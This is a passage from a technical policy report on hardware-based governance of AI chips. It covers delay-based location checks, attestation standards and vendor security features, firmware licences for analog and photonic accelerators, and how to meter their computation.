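A delay check can locate only a chip that is running and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that the method offers little visibility during shipping and storage, before chips are deployed. Smugglers often divert chips at these stages. A regulator could set a deadline for the first reply after delivery, and a missed deadline would at least reveal that a shipment had not turned up in the expected data centre.

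Silence after that first reply is harder to interpret. The chip might be broken, in storage, in a data centre with no outside connection, or in China. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips were offline at any time, inspectors would have 1,000 silent chips to explain. Analog chips in small devices might be offline far more often than GPUs in a data centre. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports a US bill to require location verification, suggests periodic on-site audits for disconnected data centres. Such audits would work well for a few large sites with known addresses, but not for thousands of small devices.

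In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) objects mainly on privacy and security grounds, arguing that tracking would expose sensitive sites and give attackers a new target. The protocol itself reveals only that a chip is within several hundred kilometres of a landmark. CAIS Action Fund replies that companies, not the government, would do the verifying, and that the bill does not require kill switches.

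The objection is stronger against monitoring software such as Nvidia's, which collects far more than location requires. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that an Israeli security firm found 32 restricted GPUs on a Chinese network in October 2026 because an older Nvidia monitoring tool was visible from outside. The firm could not tell where the chips physically were. The discovery was useful for export enforcement, but any operator could leak information about its machines in the same way. A location check that only signed random numbers would avoid most of this risk and be easier to build into a simple controller.

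Hoefer also argues that anyone can route a simple location signal through a proxy, an intermediate computer in another country. This defeats systems that rely on a network address. But a proxy cannot sign for the chip, and relaying the challenge only adds delay. A proxy would help only an owner who had already copied the key or separated it from the core.

His point about context is stronger. A GPU in Singapore might be serving a local company or training a model for a customer with ties to China. Location verification cannot distinguish these cases on any kind of chip, so a regulator who wants to control remote use also needs to know who is renting the machine.

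## Security hardware in TPUs, Trainium and other digital accelerators

Like Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Intel put secret keys in or near their accelerators, mostly so that cloud customers will trust them with private data. A regulator could reuse much of this hardware. Its usefulness would depend on whether the key is in the accelerator or only in the server around it, and on who can check the signatures made with that key.

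### Standards that vendors share

A regulator would not need a new scheme for every vendor, because several use the same standards. These include Caliptra, a design for a root of trust; SPDM, a protocol that lets a device prove its identity and its firmware; and TDISP, a procedure for attaching a device to a protected virtual machine.

Caliptra is a small block of circuitry, with its own firmware, that a designer can build into a larger chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by the industry group that publishes the design, lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as founders. The design is open source, so anyone can use it and a government could inspect it, unlike Nvidia's mostly secret design. The government would still need evidence that a finished chip contained the published circuit.

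When the chip starts, Caliptra hashes the firmware, stores the results and signs them with a key unique to that chip. The keys come from a scheme called DICE, in which each layer of code receives a secret that depends on the layer before it:

next secret = f(current secret, hash of the next layer of code)

The first secret comes from random bits that the manufacturer fixes in the chip. The function f is one-way, so a later layer cannot recover an earlier secret. If someone changes one layer, that layer and all later ones receive different secrets, and the keys made from them no longer match the chip's certificates.

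CHIPS Alliance wants these functions inside the chip. One reason, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024), is that a separate security chip communicates across the circuit board, where someone with physical access can interfere.

However, Caliptra is not a complete governance mechanism. After startup, its processor sits idle until another part of the chip sends it a request. It could sign a report or a location challenge, but the chip's arithmetic does not pass through it. It could count or stop operations only if the designer of the larger chip added the necessary connections.

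SPDM, a standard from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages that a host and a device exchange. These messages can travel over PCIe (the usual connection between a server and its cards), a slower management link or a network. The protocol does not depend on what the device computes, so an analog accelerator's controller could use it just as a GPU does, provided the controller had a protected key.

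The software that runs the server normally configures the card and could redirect its data, even if the card is genuine. TDISP lets a protected virtual machine check the card's settings and lock them before sending it anything private.

### One attestation, step by step

AMD's *SPDM Attestation* describes how to check the Alveo MA35D, a video-processing card. The check uses a signed file of reference measurements, the values that a genuine card with approved firmware should return. Some of these are hashes. Another combines the version numbers of three pieces of firmware, at three bytes each, so versions 1.4.0, 2.0.1 and 3.1.5 would give the bytes 1, 4, 0, 2, 0, 1, 3, 1, 5. A version number is weaker evidence than a hash because altered firmware could keep the old number.

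A standard SPDM exchange with such a card goes as follows.

1. **Setup.** The host finds the card, and the two agree on a version of SPDM and on cryptographic algorithms.
2. **Identity.** The card sends its certificates. The host follows them back to a root certificate that it already trusts.
3. **Challenge.** The host sends a 256-bit random number and asks for the measurements. The card signs its answer together with the number.
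4. **Comparison.** The host checks the signature and compares each measurement with the entry of the same number in the reference file.
5. **Decision.** The host accepts the card, or takes some action such as reloading its firmware or refusing to use it.

In a chip with a Caliptra block, that block would supply the certificates and the signature. Gupta (2025) recommends collecting measurements at cold boot and after each firmware update. That may be enough for a data-centre operator, but a regulator would probably also want to send challenges at times the owner cannot predict.

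A card that supports TDISP must complete more steps before a protected virtual machine can use it. The host and the card first encrypt the PCIe link between them. The card then locks its configuration and reports it to the virtual machine. If the virtual machine accepts the report, the card starts and gains access to the virtual machine's private memory. A later change to the locked settings puts the card into an error state and ends that access.

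TDISP helps governance by tying the CPU's evidence about the software in the virtual machine to the card's evidence about its own firmware. But the owner can also use the card without TDISP, so the standard cannot force anyone to produce evidence.

### What the vendors document

The table compares four product families. "Not documented" means that the vendor documents discussed in this section do not specify whether the chip has the feature.

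| Feature | Google TPU, from Trillium | AWS Trainium | AMD Instinct MI455X | Intel Gaudi 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Titan chip with keys from the factory | Nitro, in the server; in the accelerator, not documented | In the GPU | Secure firmware process on the accelerator |
| Secure boot | Yes | For the rented machine; for the accelerator, not documented | Yes; blocks untrusted firmware | Yes, on by default |
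| What attests | The TPU platform | The rented machine; for the accelerator, not documented | The GPU, through SPDM | Gaudi 2 itself; for Gaudi 3, not documented |
| Memory encryption | On the host CPU; for TPU memory, not documented | Not documented | Yes, according to AMD | Not documented |
| Link encryption | Between servers; for direct TPU links, not documented | Planned in 2024 for Trainium2 | Optional, between GPUs | Not documented |
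| Who holds the keys or checks the evidence | Google does both | AWS runs the system; any party can check | Key holder not documented; a host can check through SPDM | Certificate comes with the report; issuer not documented |

The comparison does not cover Microsoft's Maia, Huawei's Ascend or the processors of Cerebras and Groq, so it supports no conclusion about their security features. Microsoft helped found Caliptra and announced version 2.1 in October 2025 (Bryankel, *Caliptra 2.1*, 2025), but that does not show that Maia contains it. A Western regulator would need Huawei's cooperation for any mechanism in Ascend's signed firmware, whatever the hardware can do.

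Gaudi, Intel's AI accelerator, has the best-documented secure boot of the four. According to Intel, both Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 run signed firmware by default, and a one-time fuse makes the setting permanent. The chip also stores a minimum security version, which the operator has to run a command to raise. Once it is raised, the chip permanently rejects older firmware. Intel's sample output shows a minimum of 0, meaning the chip has not yet revoked any old version. A regulator would therefore want the signed report that Petrie proposed, showing the lowest version the chip still accepts.

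Gaudi 2 can produce its own attestation. *habanalabs/gaudi2* (Liberman) added a function to the accelerator's Linux driver that takes a random number from the user and returns evidence about how the device booted. In the code on the Linux kernel mailing list, the reply includes measurements, a certificate and a signature. *accel/habanalabs/gaudi2* (Haimovski, 2023) added a similar request for signed information about the device.

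The random number in Liberman's function is 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. Collecting a signature for every value would take 136 years at one per second, but about 50 days at 1,000 per second. A 32-bit number is adequate for a customer checking a rented machine, but it would be too short for a regulator whose opponent owns the chip for years. Using longer numbers might need only a change to the firmware and driver.

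The MI455X, which AMD launched in July 2026, is a GPU, but its security does not depend on Nvidia. AMD says it has an on-chip root of trust, SPDM support and a trusted execution environment with "Trusted I/O", which suggests TDISP, though AMD does not name the standard. Link encryption can extend a virtual machine's protection across several GPUs, and up to 72 of them share one such network in a rack. In another document, AMD claims memory encryption. These are AMD's own descriptions of a new product, and they don't include figures for how much the security features slow it down, which Asad and Grunseid measured on Nvidia's Blackwell.

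The evidence on Trainium, Amazon's AI accelerator, concerns the machine around the chip. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs its servers with Nitro, a set of custom chips and software that also keeps AWS staff out of customers' data. AWS offers signed proof, which any party can check, of the software, drivers and boot process on a rented virtual machine. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a conference talk by AWS staff, describes extending this proof to virtual machines with AI accelerators. The proof could show that approved software has started on a machine with Trainium attached but, unlike a key in the chip, would not necessarily show which Trainium chip was attached.

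AWS did plan to bring the accelerator inside the protected area. AWSInsider (2024) reported that Trainium2 would support encryption from the customer to the chip. That could mean Trainium2 has its own key, since the encrypted connection would end at the chip, but a 2024 plan is weak evidence about the chips AWS later installed.

### Google as operator and verifier

Google's TPUs have good security hardware, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. Titan, Google's security chip, sits between the memory that holds a machine's boot code and the processors that run it. It checks signatures and can revoke old code, and a machine that fails the check cannot join Google's production systems. Google Cloud also lists TPUs among the chips that Caliptra can protect, but does not say which generation.

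Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that processes private data from users' phones on Google's servers. Google extended its security hardware to TPUs for this purpose, starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. The TPU machines in the service run only attested software, and no administrator can log in to them.

Each machine attests to Google using a key that Google tied to the machine's Titan chip at the factory. Google compares the resulting evidence with its reference values. If they match, the machine receives credentials that let it communicate with the rest of the service.

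*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports on an audit that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the audit and found that the checks on servers all ultimately depend on Borg Prime, the system that assigns work across Google's network. Borg Prime examines a server's evidence and issues a temporary signed token, which other servers accept instead of examining the evidence themselves.

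Anderson and colleagues concluded that this gives users strong protection against a rogue employee, but not against Google as an organisation, which could have Borg Prime issue false tokens. They considered this unavoidable because the TPU has to work on unencrypted data, so users must trust the company that designed it. Mathematical methods that compute on encrypted data can handle simple tasks such as producing a signature, but modern AI inference needs millions to billions of times more computation.

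Protection from rogue employees may satisfy a phone user, but a regulator wants to know what Google itself is doing. Google publishes hashes of Private AI Compute's software and has said it will let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. That would help an outsider confirm what runs inside the service, but it would not reveal how many TPUs Google has elsewhere or what it trains on them.

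Domestic regulators have alternatives to independent attestation. Google is one company with known buildings, and a government with jurisdiction over it can demand records or send auditors. Attestation would be worth more in a treaty, because a rival state has no reason to accept assurances from Google or from a regulator in Google's own country.

### Chips outside their designer's data centres

Some custom accelerators run outside the data centres of the companies that designed them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that AWS AI Factories place Trainium chips and Nvidia hardware in customers' existing data centres. AWS built the service mainly for governments and regulated industries.

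This makes verification easier in one respect, because the verifier and the holder are different organisations: AWS can check machines in someone else's building. AWS would still have the conflict of interest that led Petrie to keep licensing decisions away from manufacturers.

It is harder in another respect, because Google counts the guards and barriers at its data centres among the protections for Private AI Compute, and those would not protect a TPU that Google sold or installed elsewhere. The customer could then remove the accelerators from the server, so a key in the server would be poor evidence about them.

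If only Google can interpret a TPU's evidence, a TPU that has been sold would have to keep contacting Google, or Google would have to give the buyer the certificates and reference values needed to check it. If the buyer ran the checks, the operator would again be verifying itself, but without Google's record of outside audits. It would be better for a regulator to receive the certificates and reference values directly and send its own challenges to the chip.

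AMD and Intel already sell accelerators to companies that run them in their own buildings. Because neither vendor operates these machines, a signed report from the accelerator itself is more useful there. AMD also keeps signed manufacturing records for some products, from design to finished chip, and its *Why Device Provenance Matters* lists export violations among the reasons for them. A regulator could use such records to start a register of genuine chips, but the records would not show where a chip went after leaving the factory.

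### What new firmware could add

Attestation needs the fewest changes. For Gaudi 2 and the MI455X, a regulator mainly needs the vendor's root certificate, its reference measurements and a way to send challenges to the chip. For TPUs in Google's data centres, most of the work is outside the chip and involves giving another verifier access to Google's internal checks. If Trainium has a secret key, new firmware could probably use it for attestation. Otherwise, a regulator would have to accept evidence about the whole machine or wait for a new chip.

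Location verification could use the attestation keys, since attestation already includes signing an answer to a random challenge. The main obstacle is speed, because vendors designed these exchanges for occasional checks and the answer passes through a driver and a host before it reaches the network. If that added 50 milliseconds that the landmark server timing the reply could not subtract, the bound on the chip's distance would grow by 7,500 kilometres, since light can travel 150 kilometres and back in a millisecond. Firmware could avoid most of the delay by signing after the timed exchange. An accelerator without its own key would need new hardware.

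Firmware could also enforce a basic licence, for example on Gaudi 2. The chip already runs only signed code. Its driver sets the maximum power by sending a request to the firmware, so the firmware has some control over the power the chip needs for computation. The firmware could require a valid licence before raising that maximum or starting work.

Recording which licences the chip has used would be harder. Gaudi 2's fuses can be written only when a management controller on the board switches on the power for it. This protects the fuses from accidental changes and from an attacker who controls only the host, but the owner controls the board. An owner could leave the power off to stop the chip from recording a licence, then reuse that licence. Petrie's alternative, a random number that the regulator signs at each startup, needs no fuses and would suit Gaudi better.

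Google's expiring tokens already work somewhat like licences, since a server without one cannot take part in the service. But they control only the connections between servers, so a TPU disconnected from Google's network could presumably still compute. A licence for TPUs in a customer's building would therefore need a check in the TPU's own firmware. The tokens are still a good model for issuing frequent permissions to a large fleet, and Google has the systems to do it.

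New firmware also has to reach the chips. Google and AWS can update the machines they operate without asking anyone else. Owners of Gaudi or Instinct cards can decline an update that would add a licence check, and on Gaudi the owner also decides when to revoke the old firmware. Vendors could respond by withholding support or new features, but an owner whose software works and who needs no support could still refuse. Firmware licences would therefore be much more dependable on cards that leave the factory with the check installed and all earlier firmware revoked.

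Every vendor would have to make new chips to include Petrie's security blocks. The blocks would use a small share of a large chip's transistors. The MI455X has 320 billion, so 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.125% of them. But the designers would have to spread the blocks across the eight pieces of silicon that do the chip's arithmetic, because placing them all beside the root of trust, though simpler, would leave an owner with only one small area to attack.

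## Controllers and host processors around analog and photonic cores

The digital electronics around an analog or photonic core could hold the same kinds of keys and signed firmware as a TPU or a Gaudi card. How firmly they could constrain the core depends on the packaging, which varies widely between devices.

### Five devices

Lightmatter, a Californian company, presented a photonic processor in *Nature* in 2025. The company's *A New Kind of Computer* describes a package of six chips with 50 billion transistors and about a million photonic components. Four of the chips are photonic cores, stacked with digital control chips. The electronics scale each block of numbers to suit the limited range of the converters, then scale the results back. Temperature affects photonic components so strongly that Lightmatter had to stabilise each one with dedicated circuits. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer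 chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that each core contains the analog and mixed-signal circuits it needs to operate. Without the control chips, a core would still have those circuits but no source of weights or inputs.

Lightelligence published its own processor, PACE, at the same time. Liu, Hua and colleagues, who work for the company, describe its photonic chip in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026). The chip has more than 16,000 components and is bonded directly to a control chip, so each control signal starts micrometres from the component it sets. PACE mainly solves optimisation problems. The control chip turns a list of zeros and ones into dark and bright beams, and the photonic chip multiplies them by the weights. The control chip then compares each result with a threshold to produce a new list,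 and the process repeats until the list stops changing. Every round passes through the control chip, so the photonic chip cannot complete a computation alone.

*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh et al., 2022) describes an IBM chip with analog and digital circuits on the same die. Each of its 64 cores has an array of memory cells, 256 analog-to-digital converters, a fixed circuit that programs the weights and a digital unit that corrects the results. A separate test board runs the chip and carries data from one layer of a network to the next. The chip's owner could replace this board, but not the logic inside the cores.

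The controller in Microsoft's analog optical computer does much less. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine built from 16 tiny LEDs, two liquid-crystal modulators that display the weights, photodetectors and standard analog components. Signals travel around a loop, first as light and then as electricity, until they settle, and each trip takes about 20 nanoseconds. Digital electronics set the weights and amplifier gains beforehand and read the answer at the end, but take no part in the loop.

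The digital side of the Microsoft prototype does most of the multiplication. To classify a small image, it first reduces 784 pixels to 16 numbers and later turns the optical loop's 16 settled values into scores for 10 classes. That takes 784 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,704 multiplications. The loop applies 256 weights in each of about nine rounds, which takes about 2,300 multiplications. A larger machine could move much more of the work into the optics.

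EnCharge AI's EN100 is a commercial analog chip for laptops and workstations. It adds up electric charge instead of current, which IEEE Spectrum describes as a possible solution to the noise in other analog designs. Its specification, *EN100*, lists RISC-V processors that coordinate the chip's work. It does not mention secure boot or attestation, though such processors could run the code for both.

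| Device | Core | Controller and its process | How they connect | Without the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | Four photonic chips, each with 128 × 128 weights | Control chips, 12 nm | Stacked in one package | No weights or inputs |
| PACE | One photonic chip with 64 × 64 weights | Control chip, 28 nm | Bonded in one package | No inputs, thresholds or repeated rounds |
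| IBM's 64-core chip | 64 memory arrays, each with 256 × 256 weights | Logic in every core, 14 nm, plus a test board | Logic on the same die; board outside | Another board could take over, but the logic stays |
| Microsoft's optical computer | LEDs, modulators, photodetectors and analog circuits | Separate digital electronics | Circuit boards | Other electronics could take over |
| EN100 | Arrays of capacitors | RISC-V processors, 16 nm | Same chip | The owner cannot separate them |

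### What the controller and host can supply

Either the controller or the host processor could run most of a governance mechanism, but only the controller is well placed to stop the core.

| Requirement | Controller | Host processor |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Possible, with fuses and protected storage | Common in server CPUs, but identifies the server |
| Code that nobody can silently replace | Signed firmware or fixed circuits | Signed boot, which does not bind the accelerator |
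| Counter or clock | Its own clock, plus a permanent record of used licences | Covers only work that passes through this host |
| A way to stop useful work | Can withhold weights, inputs or results | Can refuse work, but another host could supply it |
| Channel to a verifier | Through the host | Its own network connection |

Relying on the host is a problem in Lightmatter's server because its two Intel Xeon CPUs serve up to eight photonic processors, each on a standard PCIe card that an owner could move to another server. The host can still carry messages between the controller and a regulator. It could delay or drop those messages, but it could not forge a signature from a key inside the controller. It could also provide evidence about the software that prepared the work, as a confidential virtual machine does for an Nvidia GPU.

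A controller needs additions to meet all five requirements. The published descriptions of these five devices do not mention a protected key. The circuit that programs the weights in IBM's chip is a fixed state machine, so it has no firmware for an owner to replace, but it could check a licence only if the designer had built in that check. Microsoft's optical loop has no clock, so a meter for it would have to use the clock of the surrounding electronics or count the answers those electronics read.

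### A licence that controls weight loading

Weight loading is a natural place to enforce a licence because every neural network needs its weights. *AI-on-Chip Systems* points out that no commercially scalable optical memory exists, so photonic accelerators have to fetch weights from electronic memory through converters. A controller on that path could combine Petrie's licence with the attestation steps that digital accelerators already use:

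1. When the power comes on, the path that carries weights to the core is closed, and it stays closed during secure boot.
2. The firmware loads the core's calibration values and includes their hash, along with its own, in any attestation report.
3. The host passes on a licence, which the controller checks as in Petrie's design before adding the allowance to its meter.
4. The controller opens the weight path and loads the network, computing a hash of the weights as they pass.
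5. When the allowance runs out, the controller closes the path and clears any weights still in the core.

A regulator could use the hash in the fourth step to identify which network the chip had loaded, which an Nvidia GPU's own report does not cover. This would work only for networks the regulator already had on file. Slightly changing a single weight would produce a completely different hash but hardly affect what the network does.

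How quickly the fifth step takes effect depends on how long the core keeps its weights. On the EN100, it would take effect almost immediately. In *The 1000X Play for 2035*, Gopalakrishnan (2025), EnCharge's chief technology officer, says the design does not keep weights fixed in place and can swap them as a digital chip does. The EN100 laptop card reads its memory at up to 68 gigabytes per second. A language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights occupies 8 gigabytes, so one pass through it takes at least 8 / 68 ≈ 0.12 seconds. An ordinary language model needs a pass for each step of text generation, so the model would stop within a fraction of a second.

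IBM's chip keeps its weights when the power is off, so an owner could load a network under a valid licence and keep using it after the licence expired, unless the chip also blocked inputs or results. The digital unit in each core would be a good place to block results, since all of the core's results pass through it.

The weights in phase-change memory do fade. A cell's conductance G, which represents a weight, falls with time t according to

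G(t) = G(t₀) × (t / t₀)^(−ν)

where t₀ is the time of an earlier measurement and ν is the drift exponent. If ν were 0.05, a cell would have about 74% of its first-day conductance after a year, because 365^(−0.05) ≈ 0.74. One correction factor per core can compensate for much of this. Some error remains because the cells drift at slightly different rates. Drift is therefore no substitute for an expiry date: a regulator could not choose when it made a network useless, and the owner could slow the decline by adjusting the correction factor.

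The controller in Microsoft's computer could stop the computation by blanking the modulators that display the weights or by opening an electronic switch that completes the loop. The modulators and the switch are separate components on or next to a circuit board, so an owner could take control of them without altering a chip.

### Calibration as a lock

A regulator could also try to enforce licences by withholding calibration values. Analog cores need these values to correct for small manufacturing differences, and the vendor could measure them at the factory without storing them on the device. Each licence would then include the values for one core, encrypted so that only that core's controller could read them. An unlicensed core would still run but produce wrong answers.

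Security researchers have proposed similar locks for programmable analog circuits such as radio receivers. The tuning settings differ from chip to chip, so they can act as a key that someone who copies the chip does not have. Several analog locking schemes have been broken, however. It is unclear whether anyone has tried calibration as a licence lock on an AI accelerator. Le Gallo, Kalinin, Liu and their colleagues treat calibration purely as a way to get accurate results.

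The lock would have to cause large errors, because neural networks can learn to tolerate small ones. Le Gallo and colleagues trained an image classifier with simulated weight errors twice as large as the programming noise, and added random output errors of about 10% of the full range. On the chip, the classifier was right 92.81% of the time, compared with 93.67% in software. An owner with a poorly calibrated core could similarly train networks to tolerate its errors.

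More seriously, the owner can probably measure the missing values. Kalinin and colleagues calibrated their optical computer by running 93 reference matrices, comparing the results with digital calculations and adjusting each channel's gain. Anyone who can supply inputs to a core and read its raw outputs can do something similar.

IBM's chip has 64 × 256 = 16,384 converters. Suppose each had one secret 8-bit setting. An owner could never try every combination, but would not need to, because each converter has its own output and can be tuned separately:

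16,384 converters × 256 settings ≈ 4.2 million measurements

This would take about 70 minutes at one measurement per millisecond. The error shrinks as a guess at a calibration setting gets closer to the correct value, whereas a nearly correct guess at a cryptographic key is no more useful than a random one.

The chip could hide its raw outputs or limit how often anyone can take measurements. Both measures require a controller the owner cannot bypass, and that controller could enforce the licence itself. Calibration would be more useful as a lock on a core with a separate controller, but the owner of such a core can connect other instruments and measure it directly.

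An expiring licence would work better if it relied on values that soon went out of date. Photonic cores do need frequent corrections. According to *AI-on-Chip Systems*, a temperature change of 0.1 °C can noticeably shift the wavelength at which a ring-shaped modulator works. But the controller has to make these corrections continuously and cannot wait for a regulator to send them. The regulator could therefore supply only values that change slowly, which an owner would have plenty of time to measure.

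Better analog hardware may also need less calibration. Gopalakrishnan describes the EN100's capacitors as intrinsically precise and claims the chip matches the accuracy of 8-bit digital arithmetic. If that is right, EnCharge has few corrections to withhold. Withholding calibration therefore looks more like an extra obstacle behind a licence check than a replacement for one.

### Replacing the controller

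Any of these mechanisms fails if the owner can connect the core to a controller that lacks it. A core that only guides and dims light cannot prevent this, because it responds to whatever drives it. The programmable photonic chip in *LightIN* can supply a hardware fingerprint by which a controller could recognise its own core, but that check is lost if the owner replaces the controller.

The difficulty of replacing a controller depends on how the maker packaged it.

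| Arrangement | New controller | New calibration | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate boards | A programmable board with suitable converters | The owner can measure the core directly | A driver for the new board |
| One package | A new chip with matching contacts | Weight settings, plus any stabilisation the old controller provided | A driver, and any number format that the old controller handled |
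| One die | A new version of the whole chip | Every new chip needs its own | Existing software, if the copy accepts the same commands |

Separate boards offer the least protection. A competent laboratory could probably build another board for the core of Meyer and colleagues, which has only 27 weight settings. An owner of Microsoft's computer could build an ungoverned copy of the entire machine from parts already on the market. A copy with 256 weights hardly matters, but Kalinin and colleagues envisage machines with 0.1 to 2 billion weights, made from 50 to 1,000 optical modules about 4 centimetres across. The maker of those modules could put a key and a licence check inside each one.

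A shared package is much harder to take apart. An owner would have to separate the bonded chips without damaging the photonic one, then design and manufacture a replacement for the electronic chip with contacts that line up with the photonic chip's. PACE has 4,096 weights and Lightmatter's processor has 65,536, so both would be harder to connect to an outside board than a core with 27 weights. Longer wires would also add capacitance, which PACE keeps low by placing the control signals close to the optics.

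Photonic chips would be easier to divert before packaging, because someone who obtained them loose could attach ungoverned controllers without taking anything apart. A regulator would therefore need to track loose photonic chips as well as finished accelerators. This may be manageable while few factories can do the work. techpartner.news' *Lightmatter shows new type of computer chip* reports that GlobalFoundries, a large contract chipmaker, made Lightmatter's package of chips. An auditor could compare the number of photonic chips leaving such a factory with the number of finished packages.

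The photonic chip could also contain part of the lock. Lightmatter's cores already include electronics, so a designer could perhaps add a small circuit that kept the core switched off until the controller had proved its identity. To bypass the lock, an owner would then have to defeat that circuit as well as replace the controller. A purely optical chip could not include such a circuit because it has no electronics.

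A single die solves the replacement problem only if the security mechanism is on that die. If IBM's chip relied on a licence check in its test board, the owner could avoid it by using another board. A check inside each of the 64 cores would be far better, since defeating one would unlock only one sixty-fourth of the chip. At Petrie's estimate of 40,000 transistors per security block, 64 blocks would need about 2.6 million transistors in total.

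Even then, an attacker with the right equipment could try to alter the circuits. The controllers in these devices are made on 12 to 28 nanometre processes, so they lack the protection that Petrie expects from features below 7 nanometres. The attacker would have 64 separate checks to alter, which would make up for some of the missing protection.

An owner who replaces a controller also has to make the core useful again. Natalino, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Performance Tradeoffs of General-Purpose Digital Hardware and Application-Specific Analog Hardware* that analog devices still lack clear programming procedures. Tuning a network on the hardware usually requires lengthy calibration and extra monitoring. Preparing it on a digital model of the hardware is easier to repeat across devices, but the model generally doesn't match the real core exactly. The vendor's software would be less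 of an obstacle, because an owner could copy it and design the new controller to accept the same commands.

Much of this is a one-time cost. If designing a replacement controller and its software cost $50 million (an assumed figure), that would be $50,000 per accelerator for 1,000 accelerators but $500 for 100,000. Calibration and any repackaging would add to the cost of each one. A smuggler with a few hundred accelerators would probably give up, but a government with a large stock of them, or a factory supplying loose photonic chips, might not.

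## Metering analog and photonic computation

A controller can stop an analog core by withholding its weights, but enforcing a usage-limited licence or a reporting threshold also requires measuring how much the core has computed. A meter on a digital chip can count arithmetic operations. An analog core produces a set of weighted sums at once, with no separate operations to count, so its meter has to count activity around the core and convert the total into a measure of computation.

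### What a digital meter counts

Petrie's licences count clock cycles, and the H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations. Even the operation counts need interpretation, because they can include operations that the model doesn't need. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) distinguish the operations that a chip executes from those that the model's algorithm requires. If a chip repeats part of a calculation, a meter on the chip counts the repeated operations too.

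The number of operations a chip can perform per clock cycle also depends on the number format. An Nvidia A100 can perform at most 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers in its ordinary arithmetic units, but 624 trillion on 8-bit integers in its specialised ones, so the same number of cycles can represent 32 times as many operations. A meter that counts cycles therefore gives only an upper limit on the arithmetic performed, and one that counts operations should also record the format.

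Operation counters suitable for governance do not exist yet, even for digital chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this kind, and that wide deployment would take another 4 years.

### From operations to conversions

Suppose an analog array has M inputs and N outputs. Each output is a sum of M products, which takes a digital chip M multiplications and about M additions. One matrix-vector product therefore stands for 2MN operations. The results leave the array as N analog values, and the chip needs at least N conversions to turn them into numbers:

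operations per conversion ≤ 2MN / N = 2M

Each core in IBM's 64-core chip has M = N = 256:

2 × 256 × 256 = 131,072 operations per product

131,072 / 256 = 512 operations per conversion

A training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would then need at least

10²⁵ / 512 ≈ 1.95 × 10²² conversions

or about 7.6 × 10¹⁹ matrix-vector products. If each converter took a billion samples per second, finishing in 100 days would require about 2.3 million converters, or 8,800 arrays of this size. One counter per array would reach about 8.6 × 10¹⁵ products in that time, which fits in 53 bits. Counting is cheap, and the difficulty lies in deciding what the count means.

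The calculation assumes that every operation in the run is part of such a product. Training also updates the weights, and an array that changed its weights in place could make those updates without any output conversions.

A designer could put the meter in the controller, which starts each product, or beside the converters. The controller can record the dimensions of each product, but a compromised controller could report too few products. A converter count gives less information about the work but is harder to avoid, since digital results have to pass through the converters. Using both would allow a cross-check. For example, if an IBM core reported a million products and 300 million conversions, the mismatch would need an explanation, because a million full products require only 256 million conversions. Neither count includes multiplications done by the digital circuits around the core,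 which need a separate meter.

### Slices, idle rows and precision

In practice, a conversion often represents far fewer than 2M operations. Analog cells and converters handle only a few bits reliably, so many designs split each number into slices and process the slices separately. Andrulis, Emer and Sze (2023), in *RAELLA*, explain how this increases the number of conversions. Their analysis of converter energy implies a simple formula:

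conversions per multiply-add = input slices × weight slices / active rows

Each row of the array carries one input. If 8-bit weights are split into four slices and 8-bit inputs into eight, one result takes 32 conversions instead of one, so each conversion on a 256-row array represents 16 operations instead of 512. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023) uses the same relationship for chips that store one bit of a weight per column. It assumes one conversion per column, which is true of most designs it covers, but one shares a 4-bit converter among every four columns.

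Idle rows have a similar effect. A network layer with 16 inputs leaves 240 of the 256 rows unused, yet each column still needs a conversion. Some designs also activate at most 16 rows at a time to allow simpler converters.

| Arrangement | Operations per output conversion | Conversions for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 256 rows, no slicing | 512 | 2.0 × 10²² |
| 256 rows, four weight slices and eight input slices | 16 | 6.3 × 10²³ |
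| 256 rows with 16 active, no slicing | 32 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Photonic core with nine inputs, one pass | 18 | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| Same photonic core, four passes converted separately | 4.5 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

A regulator can get a safe upper bound on the work by multiplying the number of conversions by 2M. On the sliced array this would overstate the work 32-fold, so an honest owner would reach a licence limit after doing about 3% of the permitted computation. A fairer meter would use the actual number of slices and active rows. Those settings would have to come from firmware the owner cannot change, because an owner who declared many slices but used few could hide most of the work.

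Even a fixed rate for each chip model may be inaccurate. RAELLA, the design of Andrulis and colleagues, slices each layer's weights in one of 108 ways. It starts with large input slices and repeats the calculation with smaller ones when a result exceeds the converter's range, so the number of conversions depends partly on the data. The number varies even more between designs. RAELLA needs up to 14 times fewer conversions than comparable accelerators that preserve accuracy, and another design, TIMELY, needs up to 512 times fewer per multiply-add than the older design ISAAC.

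Precision limits how many rows a designer can usefully sum before each conversion. Adding the products of 4-bit slices over 512 rows can produce a sum that needs 17 bits. Doubling the number of rows halves the conversions but adds a bit to each sum. Because an extra bit can quadruple a converter's power, the total conversion energy may then double. TIMELY avoids this increase by discarding 16 bits of each sum, but networks then need retraining to recover the lost accuracy. An owner willing to retrain could therefore get more useful work from each conversion than a regulator expected, though never more than 2M operations if every sum passes through a converter.

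### Computation between conversions

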